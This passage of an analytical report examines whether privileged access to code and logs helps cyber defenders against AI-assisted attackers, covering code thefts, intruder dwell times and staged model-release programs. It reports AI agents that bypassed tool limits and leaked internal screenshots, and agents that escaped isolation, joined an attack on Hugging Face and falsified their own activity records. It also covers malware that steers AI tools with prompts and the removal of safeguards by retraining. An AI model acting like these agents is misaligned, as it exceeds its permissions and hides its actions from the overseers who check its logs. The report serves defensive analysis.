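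This privacy also helps defenders. McMurry and colleagues ran two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, on the hospitals' own premises, so the hospitals could search their records without sending patients' notes to an outside AI company.

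## How attackers obtain the data, and why some defenders cannot use it

Privileged access helps defenders only if they can use it and attackers can't get it too. Intruders regularly steal source code and internal records from large companies. Many organizations lack the staff, money or legal permission to run a good model on the records they hold.

### Stolen source code

F5, a Seattle company, sells BIG-IP, a line of products that direct and protect internet traffic for large organizations. On August 9, 2025, it discovered that hackers working for a foreign government had broken into its systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). The hackers had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and details of vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. People whom F5 briefed said the hackers got in late in 2023, more than a year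 and a half before F5 discovered them. According to Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), they entered through F5's own software, which the company had left exposed to the internet because its staff hadn't followed the advice it gives customers.

Hackers also took source code from two of the largest technology companies in 2026.

| Company | How the intruders got in | What they took | When the company found out |
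|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | F5's own software, left vulnerable and exposed | Parts of the BIG-IP source code, details of unfixed flaws | August 2025 |
| GitHub | An employee's computer, through a malicious add-on for a code editor | About 3,800 internal code collections | May 2026 |
| Meta | An employee's stolen login | Code for some products, personal data on about 1,500 people | Some weeks before October 13, 2026 |

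The GitHub theft included internal configuration data as well as code, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). ThaiCERT's *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that GitHub disconnected the employee's computer from its network once it noticed the breach. Most of the people affected by the Meta theft were Meta employees in the US, according to Kovacs's *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (2026). InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026) reports that business data, including the code, made up about 99% of what the hackers took from Meta. Meta hadn't expected to lose any personal data from GitHub because its rules forbid staff to keep such data there.

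Attackers can also steal write access. In November 2026 the German software company SAP confirmed a security incident, and the magazine Der Spiegel reported that hackers had obtained employees' access tokens, which let them copy and change SAP's source code. SAP didn't disclose the nature of the intrusion but had found no evidence that anyone reached customers' business data (Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). If Der Spiegel is right, the hackers could have planted a flaw in software that SAP's customers would later install.

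The intruders at GitHub and Meta used an employee's computer or login, and those at SAP reportedly did too. A company could therefore remove every flaw from its products and still have its code stolen.

### What a thief gains

A thief with a complete, current copy of the code can give a model the same material as the owner can. In the notation of the opening section, the attacker's result A(m) rises to the owner's result D(m), and the value of access falls to zero. On the AnonVul flaws, for example, an attacker using GPT-5.4 would go from finding 15 of the 132 to finding 33. Before the theft, an owner using model m stayed ahead of an attacker with a newer model, n, if D(m) was greater than A(n). Now the owner needs D(m) to be greater than D(n), which is false whenever the newer model is better at reading code.

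The US government reasoned similarly about F5. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, quotes CISA's warning that the code stolen from F5 could give the hackers "a technical advantage". By reading and running the code, they could find zero-days and write exploits for particular targets. CISA gave federal agencies a week to install F5's updates and check whether the products' management pages could be reached from the internet.

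That warning was about what the hackers could do with the code. F5 said it knew of nobody exploiting its undisclosed flaws and had no evidence that the hackers had altered its source code, though an exploit could have gone unnoticed.

AI also gives smaller criminal groups a reason to steal code. A stolen program with millions of lines used to be worth little to a thief without a team of experts to read it, but an AI agent can now do much of the reading. If having the code becomes a bigger advantage as models improve, thieves will have more reason to steal it.

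How long stolen data stays useful depends on what it is. Meta changed the passwords and keys it found in the stolen collections, which a company can do in days. Nobody can replace a large product's code that quickly, and a flaw in an old part may stay there for years. A stolen list of unfixed flaws becomes useless once the owner fixes them and customers install the patches. Telemetry goes out of date fastest, because last month's login records show almost nothing about tonight's activity. A thief who wants current records has to stay inside the network and risk discovery.

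After a theft, owners still have the advantage of deciding what goes into the next version. They also know which rules the software is supposed to enforce, which the thief may not know without also taking the documents that describe them. For products that customers run themselves, the strongest models may already be able to learn from the binary most of what a theft would reveal.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

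*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. Intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median in espionage cases was 122 days. Intruders using Brickstorm, the malicious program that the F5 hackers reportedly used, have stayed for nearly 400 days.

These figures probably understate the problem, because Mandiant can't count undiscovered intrusions. Ransomware attackers also lower the median, since they have to announce themselves to get paid. Organizations are getting better at watching their own networks, though. They found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

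Fourteen days is plenty of time to copy source code. It is also much longer than the median of 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over a simulated company network in AISI's test.

An attacker doesn't need to be good at breaking in, because some criminal groups specialize in getting into networks and pass their access to others. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the second group's arrival was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

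Intruders can also use the victim's own AI. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and keys. It looks for AI command-line tools on an infected computer and uses prepared prompts to make them search for configuration files. Lohn notes that sending data to an outside model could expose an intruder, but that risk is smaller here because a company whose employees send files to an AI service all day may not notice a few more requests from the same computer.

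Most of these break-ins don't depend on AI. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organizational failures. Models have improved a great deal since then, but attackers could already steal source code without them.

### Employees and AI agents on the inside

Some attackers get privileged access by being hired. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, and these workers receive a login, a laptop and perhaps the source code on their first day. The median time before detection in such cases was 122 days. These workers are harder for a monitoring model to detect than intruders using a stolen account, because their access is legitimate and there may be no earlier, honest behavior to compare theirs with.

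AI also makes insiders more capable. An employee in the payroll company's accounts department who can open the company's code but not understand it could now ask a model to find its weaknesses.

The company's own AI agents are also insiders. An agent has to read source code to find flaws, read logs to investigate alerts, and have write access to repair anything. Owners who use agents for these defensive tasks must therefore give privileged access to software that may misuse it. An agent can also leak data without an attacker's involvement. InternetUA reports that an investigation by Glow Labs found AI agents had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots and screen recordings from over 300 organizations. The agents had been checking code and created public storage to get around a limit in their tools.

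The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They exchanged messages through a shared software store, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. About 700 joined the attack. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

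These agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so an agent that sorts a hospital's alerts might behave quite differently. Even so, a company that relies on logs to supervise an agent shouldn't let the agent edit them. It can have a separate system collect the logs and give each agent only the permissions its task needs. Restricting permissions reduces performance somewhat, since an agent that can't see the whole network may miss the connection between two events.

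### Why owners can't always use their records

Privacy law limits what an organization may send to an outside AI company. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital generally can't have an outside company process identifiable patient records on its behalf until that company signs a contract accepting specific duties to protect them. If the developer of the best model won't sign, the hospital has to use another model. For most purposes the hospital must also share only the minimum the task requires. That limit suits a task such as listing the symptoms in a doctor's note, but not the search for an unknown intruder, because nobody knows in advance which records matter. HIPAA can cover security logs too, since a log of which employee opened which patient's file identifies the patient.

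Contracts can also restrict how defenders use data. A company that handles other businesses' data may have promised not to pass it on, and a company that licenses another firm's source code may have no right to show it to a third party. Rob T. Lee argues in *From Asymmetry to Parity* (2025) that privacy and AI regulations hinder defenders in tasks such as detecting fraudulent emails and sharing information about threats, while attackers ignore the rules. A thief who has copied a hospital's records can give them to any model.

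The rules do protect against one problem described above, because every outside company that holds a copy of the records is another place to steal them from. Mandiant saw attackers break into online software suppliers, take the keys stored there and use them to steal data from the suppliers' customers.

Cost is another obstacle. METR estimates that it investigated the OpenAI agents' behavior using about $400,000 worth of AI, which it received free. That covered experiments and the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". Most break-ins produce fewer records, but even a tenth of the $400,000 would be more than most victims could pay.

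Routine monitoring can be expensive too. Reading a million condensed log lines a day takes at least 250 million tokens, as calculated earlier. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $1,250 a day, or about $456,000 a year, which is roughly the rate at which one Tenable analyst spent money on Mythos Preview. At 10 cents per million tokens, it would cost about $9,000 a year. These prices are illustrative, but a difference this large is why a small hospital would use a cheap model for the first reading and save the best one for the few alerts that remain.

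In *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report, Withers (2025) argues that the cost of running the best models could shift the balance toward attackers. Defenders would have to run such a model on everything they own, while an attacker could run it on one promising target. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $20,000 and a hospital uses 300 programs. The hospital would pay $6 million to search them all, while an attacker could pay $20,000 to search one.

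But the hospital can share the cost of many of those searches with others that use the same programs. Withers's argument is stronger for software an organization wrote for itself, or for the way it connects its systems, because nobody else shares the cost. The argument also depends on results continuing to improve as an organization spends more on the best model. That seems true of searching for flaws, but doubling one model's budget barely improved its investigation of the Splunk contest's logs.

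Sometimes the records an AI model would need no longer exist or were never made. Many organizations delete logs after 90 days to save money. If an intruder entered 122 days before discovery, the logs from the first 32 days are gone, including any trace of how the intruder got in. The F5 hackers were nearly inactive for more than a year, which one person familiar with the case described as a tactic for outlasting companies' log storage. Intruders also prefer to hide in routers and similar devices, which have little room for logs and often can't run ordinary security software.

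### Organizations that lag behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organizations that rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. Such organizations are common. The paper cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Many of the businesses surveyed are tiny and may not need a written policy, but the low figures for such basic precautions suggest that few are ready to use AI to analyze their logs.

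Until now, many such organizations have escaped because attacks took scarce human skill. Suppose attacking a small clinic earns a criminal $2,000 on average, counting failed attempts. An attack that takes $10,000 worth of skilled work isn't worth the trouble. If AI cuts the cost to $500, attacking that clinic and thousands like it becomes profitable. The paper adds that AI will make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often recognize them by habits such as reused tools and working hours. Fear of arrest would then deter fewer of them.

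The paper's main example is Equifax, a company that keeps credit records on most American adults. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in a public software component it used. Its staff patched their systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers found it in May and took records on about 148 million people before Equifax noticed them at the end of July. Equifax's policy relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Auditors had told the company years earlier to build an accurate inventory of its systems and automate patching, but it had finished neither.

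Outsiders found Equifax's forgotten application before the company did, even though Equifax had every kind of privileged access that the claim assumes. AI could probably have found the application from the company's logs and network traffic.

The paper predicts many more attacks on weak organizations, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that they are weak. The prediction rests on economic reasoning, surveys and a few famous cases, and Mandiant's data on 2025 gives it little support so far. But Mandiant's clients can afford an investigation, and a clinic that quietly loses its records may never appear in such data.

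*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also argues that these organizations are likely to adopt AI tools that review code before tools that analyze networks. Code review tools work almost anywhere because most programmers use the same few languages, and demand from software companies should keep lowering their price. Network analysis tools have to fit each organization's mix of equipment, which takes skilled staff and time. This complicates the claim about privileged access, because telemetry gives defenders a much larger advantage than source code does, but the organizations that most need help will find it harder to use.

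The best-resourced defenders will probably gain the most. Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations, and the paper predicts that defenders who invest enough will eventually have the advantage in detecting suspicious activity. Both outcomes require someone to install the tools, connect them to the right records and act on the results.

### Ways to help more defenders use their data

Organizations can run an open-weight model on their own computers, as the hospitals in McMurry and colleagues' study did. The model may be weaker than the best commercial one, but that matters less for tasks that depend heavily on private records, such as reading doctors' notes or searching logs. The organization still has to buy suitable computers and find someone to maintain them, so this approach helps more with the legal problem than with the staffing problem.

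Shared services can help clinics that lack security staff. One security company can watch the networks of hundreds of clinics, and its analysts can use what they learn from an attack on one to protect the others. Clinics can also replace programs they run themselves with online versions whose vendors install every patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends checking a vendor's security record before buying. This matters because someone who breaks into a shared provider may reach all its clients, and the clients no longer control the logs that would reveal the break-in.

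The paper proposes that governments subsidize security audits for small firms, which would at least help them learn what they own. It notes that the US federal government already funds security work by state and local governments but not by private companies. For larger firms, it proposes letting people sue a company that loses their data after failing to meet a legal minimum standard of security. Customers now bear much of the harm from a theft, so a company can save money by neglecting security. The threat of lawsuits would have less effect on a small firm that has no lawyer and may not know the standard exists.

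Lee proposes a safe harbor that would legally protect organizations that use AI and personal data for defense under strict safeguards. This could help a large hospital or bank that has the staff and the model but hesitates over the legal risk. It would do little for most of the businesses in the UK survey, 60% of which hadn't turned on two-factor authentication even though no privacy law prevents them from doing so.

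All these measures take time. Equifax had been working on its security for two years when it was attacked, and it still had not finished. If many organizations wait until after an attack, they will also compete for the same few experts, and they may not get help quickly even if they can pay for it.

### Which problem matters more

Companies that make widely used software usually have the staff and money to run good models on their code, so theft threatens their advantage more than a lack of resources does. A single break-in can remove most of that advantage and also put their customers at risk. A federal agency that ran BIG-IP and followed all of F5's advice still became more vulnerable when attackers stole F5's code.

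For most organizations, failing to use the data matters more than having it stolen. A clinic has little source code worth stealing, and its telemetry is of limited use to a thief who has left the network. It loses its advantage mainly because nobody reads the logs. Clinics far outnumber software vendors, so this problem directly affects more defenders than theft does, though a single theft from a vendor can expose thousands of customers.

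Unread logs also make theft worse. An intruder who goes unnoticed for 122 days can copy files that whole time, and the owner can't begin to repair the damage until someone discovers the intrusion.

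## Does it matter less who gets the model first?

Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given their strongest cybersecurity models to selected defenders before anyone else. This access sequencing achieves little for a capability that outsiders can't use, and it makes every defender who isn't on the list wait.

### Access sequencing in practice

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed three ways to release a model with strong cyber capabilities. The least restrictive is Promote Access, in which the developer offers the model openly and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with early trials or subsidies. Under Manage Access, a defender gets more or fewer of the model's abilities depending on how well it can use and protect them and how many others rely on the defender. A major software supplier might get almost everything, a small security firm less, and the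 public a version with safeguards. Under Deny by Default, only a few defenders get the model.

The choice depends mainly on how capable the model is. IAPS suggests scoring it from 0 to 6 in each area of cybersecurity, where 6 matches a well-resourced government's hackers, and basing the choice on the highest score. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't account for whether an outsider could use the ability that earned the score. A model that reaches 5 only in investigating logs would face the same restrictions as one that reaches 5 only in writing exploits. IAPS does consider the area of skill, but mostly to decide which defenders should get the model.

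IAPS also warns of an "offensive overhang". If developers restrict a capability too tightly, attackers may still get something similar by stealing a model, using an open one or building their own, while most defenders go without.

Project Glasswing was close to Deny by Default at first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organizations. It predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would end the participants' head start, and that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

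OpenAI started with a wider group. It launched its program in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and by April it was expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Even so, OpenAI kept GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, for the highest tiers. That model could look for flaws in binaries without the source code, the ability that most directly weakens the advantage a vendor gets from keeping its code private.

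The program now has two levels. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue covers work such as code review, incident response and checking patches, and Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. Newer models still go to a few customers first. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Less than four weeks later, it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, again for eligible customers first.

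In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older program for vetted security teams. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) and Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describe three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Security teams, infrastructure operators of any size, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | A few days, if Anthropic meets its aim |
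| Red Team | Also authorized penetration testing | Organizations only | A few weeks |
| Specialized | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group of organizations, including Glasswing's members | Jointly with the US government |

All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1, but differ in which requests the safeguards allow. Anthropic is therefore now staggering access to particular uses of a model more than access to the model itself. The easiest tier to join covers incident response, which depends heavily on the defender's own logs.

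### The case for releasing to everyone at once

Suppose a developer releases a model that is much better at investigating break-ins, and everyone gets it on the same day. A hospital can run it that night on its own login records, which a criminal doesn't have. In the Splunk contest, even the weakest model did better with the logs than Claude Fable 5 did without them.

The attacker's result with a newer model, A(n) in the opening section's notation, stays low for this task. Holding the model back from the public would therefore do little to protect the hospital, and the hospital would lose months of better detection if it wasn't among the defenders given early access.

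Restrictions also tend to leave out the defenders with the most to gain. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) observe that the program's first partners were at the leading edge of the software industry, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lag far behind. They recommend giving priority to uses of AI that favor defense, such as patching, listing an organization's equipment, connecting alerts and responding to incidents. They don't base this recommendation on privileged access, but most of these tasks need it.

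The newest model may not be worth waiting for in tasks that depend on privileged access, such as reading a small hospital's logs, because the hospital would need a cheaper model to read them all anyway. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They criticize the developers' programs for concentrating on expensive models when many defenders need cheap ones.

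### What the order changes

The case is weaker for finding flaws in private code, because an outsider with AI can still make some progress. In the extended version of Anderson's model, attackers find a flaw at a rate of

bK/(λ′at)

per hour. As before, a and b are the speed-ups that AI gives defenders and attackers, and λ′ is the handicap of attackers who have AI but not the source code. The numbers are also the same: K = 1, t = 10,000 hours, tenfold speed-ups, and a rate of 1 in 40,000 before AI (λ = 4).

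| Who has the AI | λ′ = 1 | λ′ = 2 | λ′ = 8 | λ′ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only defenders | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Only attackers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

In the main example, the λ′ = 2 column, AI halves the protection that private code gives. Attackers there succeed ten times as often when they alone have the AI as when both sides have it. The gap is also tenfold in every other column, because λ′ cancels out of the ratio between the two rates. They differ only in the value of a, which is 1 when defenders lack the AI and 10 when they have it.

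Private code reduces the number of flaws at stake. Suppose a payroll company and its attackers each spend 9,000 hours testing with the new model, starting on the same day, and the company repairs everything it finds. After the company has tested for s hours, the attackers find flaws at an hourly rate of 1/(λ′(1,000 + s)). Adding this up from s = 0 to s = 9,000 gives ln(10)/λ′, or about 1.15 flaws when λ′ is 2. If the company instead gets the model early and does its 9,000 hours of testing before the attackers start, the attackers can expect to find about 0.32 flaws, so the head start prevents about 0.83 discoveries.

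With λ′ at 8, the same head start reduces the number of flaws attackers find by only about 0.21, from 0.29 to 0.08. The proportional reduction is unchanged, but a developer who can arrange only a limited number of head starts should give them first to the owners of code that outsiders can read easily, because that is where they prevent the most harm.

In the last column, λ′ is 40, and the attackers' lack of source code exactly cancels their tenfold speed-up, so it no longer matters whether they have the AI. In general, this happens when λ′ reaches bλ. The modest advantage that source code gave on AnonVul doesn't translate directly into a value of λ′, but it doesn't suggest one anywhere near 40. The last column fits log analysis much better than hunting for flaws.

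If both sides get the model at the same time, defenders also start out worse off than the "Both" row suggests. Attackers begin at the "Only attackers" rate because the company hasn't yet done any testing with the new model. The company could catch up on testing within days, but repairs take far longer, as the open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing found. A six-month head start therefore mostly gives defenders time for repairs, and it does little for an organization that can't make them.

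### Releasing one ability without the others

Developers train one general model rather than releasing log analysis and patch writing separately, and the same skill often serves both attackers and defenders. IAPS pairs the defender's skill of detecting threats with the attacker's skill of staying hidden. An intruder in a hospital's network could ask a model which actions usually look suspicious in a log and avoid them, but without the hospital's records, the intruder would be guessing about what looks normal there.

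The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from an engineer preparing a fix or from somebody planning a break-in. A developer who wants to open a model to everyone for defensive work has to block much of the offensive work, and will sometimes block the engineer too.

Anthropic's tests of its tiers suggest that developers can separate uses to a considerable extent. Todd reports that on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, the generally available model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The Defense tier's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team tier's safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards.

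These are the company's own results on openly offensive tasks. They don't measure how often a patient attacker could get the same help by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces, or how often the Defense tier refused a legitimate request. But if the blocks work about this well in practice, a developer could offer incident response to thousands of organizations without giving them all a tool that automates break-ins.

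Another option is to keep the model private and offer a service that runs it. A hospital could send its logs to a service that returns a list of suspicious accounts, which would be of little use to an attacker who signed up. Anthropic (2026) took this approach in October with OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects for free if they opt in. For the most dangerous capabilities, IAPS similarly suggested that a government or developer run the model and test other organizations' defenses.

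None of these controls apply to a model that people can download. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. All three researchers work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards once someone has a copy. The developer's only real choice with an open-weight model is therefore whether and when to publish it.

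### Defenders need time to connect the model

An attacker can start searching public code within minutes of getting a new model, but a hospital first has to connect the model to its logs and decide what it may read and change. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that model access is only the starting point. So defenders are slowest to start using the capabilities that need privileged access, even though who gets the model first should matter least for those capabilities.

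That is a good reason to help defenders early, but a weaker reason to keep the model from everyone else. Most of the preparation doesn't depend on which model the hospital will use. The hospital can connect its logs to an ordinary public model now and switch to a better one later. OpenAI has announced new cyber models less than four weeks apart, so a hospital that waited to be selected for access to each one might never start preparing.

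The developers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since both now offer engineers as well as models. Anthropic's program for power, water and transport systems includes on-site engineers. OpenAI plans to form a joint team with Amazon's cloud business to work with customers, and the plan includes up to $25 million in cloud credits for critical services (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场*, 2026). A US health research agency is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals, according to Ee and Kraprayoon.

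Giving some organizations access to a model before others can itself slow this work. Anthropic requires organizations in its three access tiers to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and some hospitals and banks can't agree to that. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps the data used to detect misuse in cloud storage the customer controls. The company developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases starting in the fall.

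### Attackers who need secrecy

Some attackers may not be able to use the best models even after a public release. PentesterLab (2026), whose founder sells security training, points out that teams who develop exploits for sale can't reveal their targets to anyone, which rules out sending code to Anthropic or OpenAI. Many of these teams also work on networks with no internet connection. They have to use open-weight models, which are months behind the best ones, while the owner of the code can send it to the best model available.

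For these teams, any release of a hosted model acts as access sequencing, even without a list of approved users. The handicap is moderate. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates of three to seven months for Chinese models. Lee's Firefox exploits came from one of these models.

Companies can catch up faster through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers, often through networks of fake accounts, and training their own model on them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, used distillation to copy the cyber capabilities of leading US models. According to Anthropic's early evidence, new defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If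 the reduction lasts, head starts could get longer.

Many criminals also have little need for secrecy. Someone attacking thousands of poorly defended clinics can use a stolen account and doesn't much mind if a provider discovers one attempt. Anthropic says that some recent misuse involved the stolen logins of business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring. Stolen logins also weaken access sequencing, because each approved defender gives attackers another target through which to reach the model. Protecting 200 organizations with good security is easier than protecting 20,000 that include small utilities, though giving access to the larger group helps far more defenders.

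### Requiring proof of control

A developer could ask users to prove that they control a system before a model will test it. Automated services that issue website certificates, which let browsers confirm a site's identity, already ask for similar proof. The applicant must publish a particular code on the site or in the domain's public records, which only someone able to change them can do. A testing service could make the same request, or ask the user to add a file to the official version of a code repository.

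Such a check tests write access, so a thief with a copy of the source code would fail it. Attacking a live website from outside normally needs no privileged access, but a model that requires proof of control is useful only to somebody who has that control. In the calculation above, a check that worked perfectly would keep attackers in the "Only defenders" row even after a public release, as long as no other capable model was available.

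Current programs require something weaker. OpenAI says Daybreak requests must concern systems, accounts or data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers applicants' identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, and users are responsible for staying within the approved scope. OpenAI therefore checks applicants but mostly takes their word that they may test the target. Anthropic goes further in its Specialized tier, where it verifies with the US government that an organization has authority to test systems such as power grids, but few organizations qualify.

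OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a related protection, a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help with agents that go outside their scope, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. It doesn't help against a user who sets a dishonest scope.

Proof of control would work best for live websites and worst for code. An attacker can copy a public program into a new repository, prove control of the copy and ask for its flaws. Someone who has stolen private code or bought a program as a binary can do the same. The service could recognize well-known public programs but not private code it has never seen.

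A strict rule would also shut out people who find and report flaws in software they don't control. Adam Kues had no control over WordPress when the agents found a way to take over its sites. Penetration testers would be easier to accommodate because their clients could provide the proof. For public code, a developer would probably need a separate route for researchers with a good record, like Anthropic's Defense tier.

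### Five capabilities compared

The table applies the four tests to the main capabilities. The last column estimates how much it matters whether attackers get a new model before defenders have had time to use it.

| Capability | Much worse without privileged access? | Do attackers lack that access, with no cheap substitute? | Does the output help defense more than attack? | Can the holder act on it? | Importance of order |
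|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in private code | Partly: about 1.6 times the success rate with the code | Partly: binaries and theft can replace it; best protected if the vendor runs every copy | Not until the owner fixes the flaw | Usually, if the vendor has enough engineers | High for products that customers install, medium for online services |
| Finding flaws in public code | No | No | Not until users install the fix | Maintainers can, but many are overloaded | Very high |
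| Investigating logs | Yes | Mostly, though an intruder may read or alter some | Yes | Only if someone is watching | Low |
| Patching | Writing a patch: only if the code is private. Releasing and installing it: yes | Yes, unless they steal an administrator's login | Yes once installed, but a published patch reveals the flaw | Yes, though testing and installing take time | Low for the repair itself, high for models that can turn patches into exploits |
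| Searching institutional records, such as patient notes and payments | Yes | Mostly | Yes, except for results such as lists of DNA sequences that escape screening | Partly: another organization often has to act | Low |
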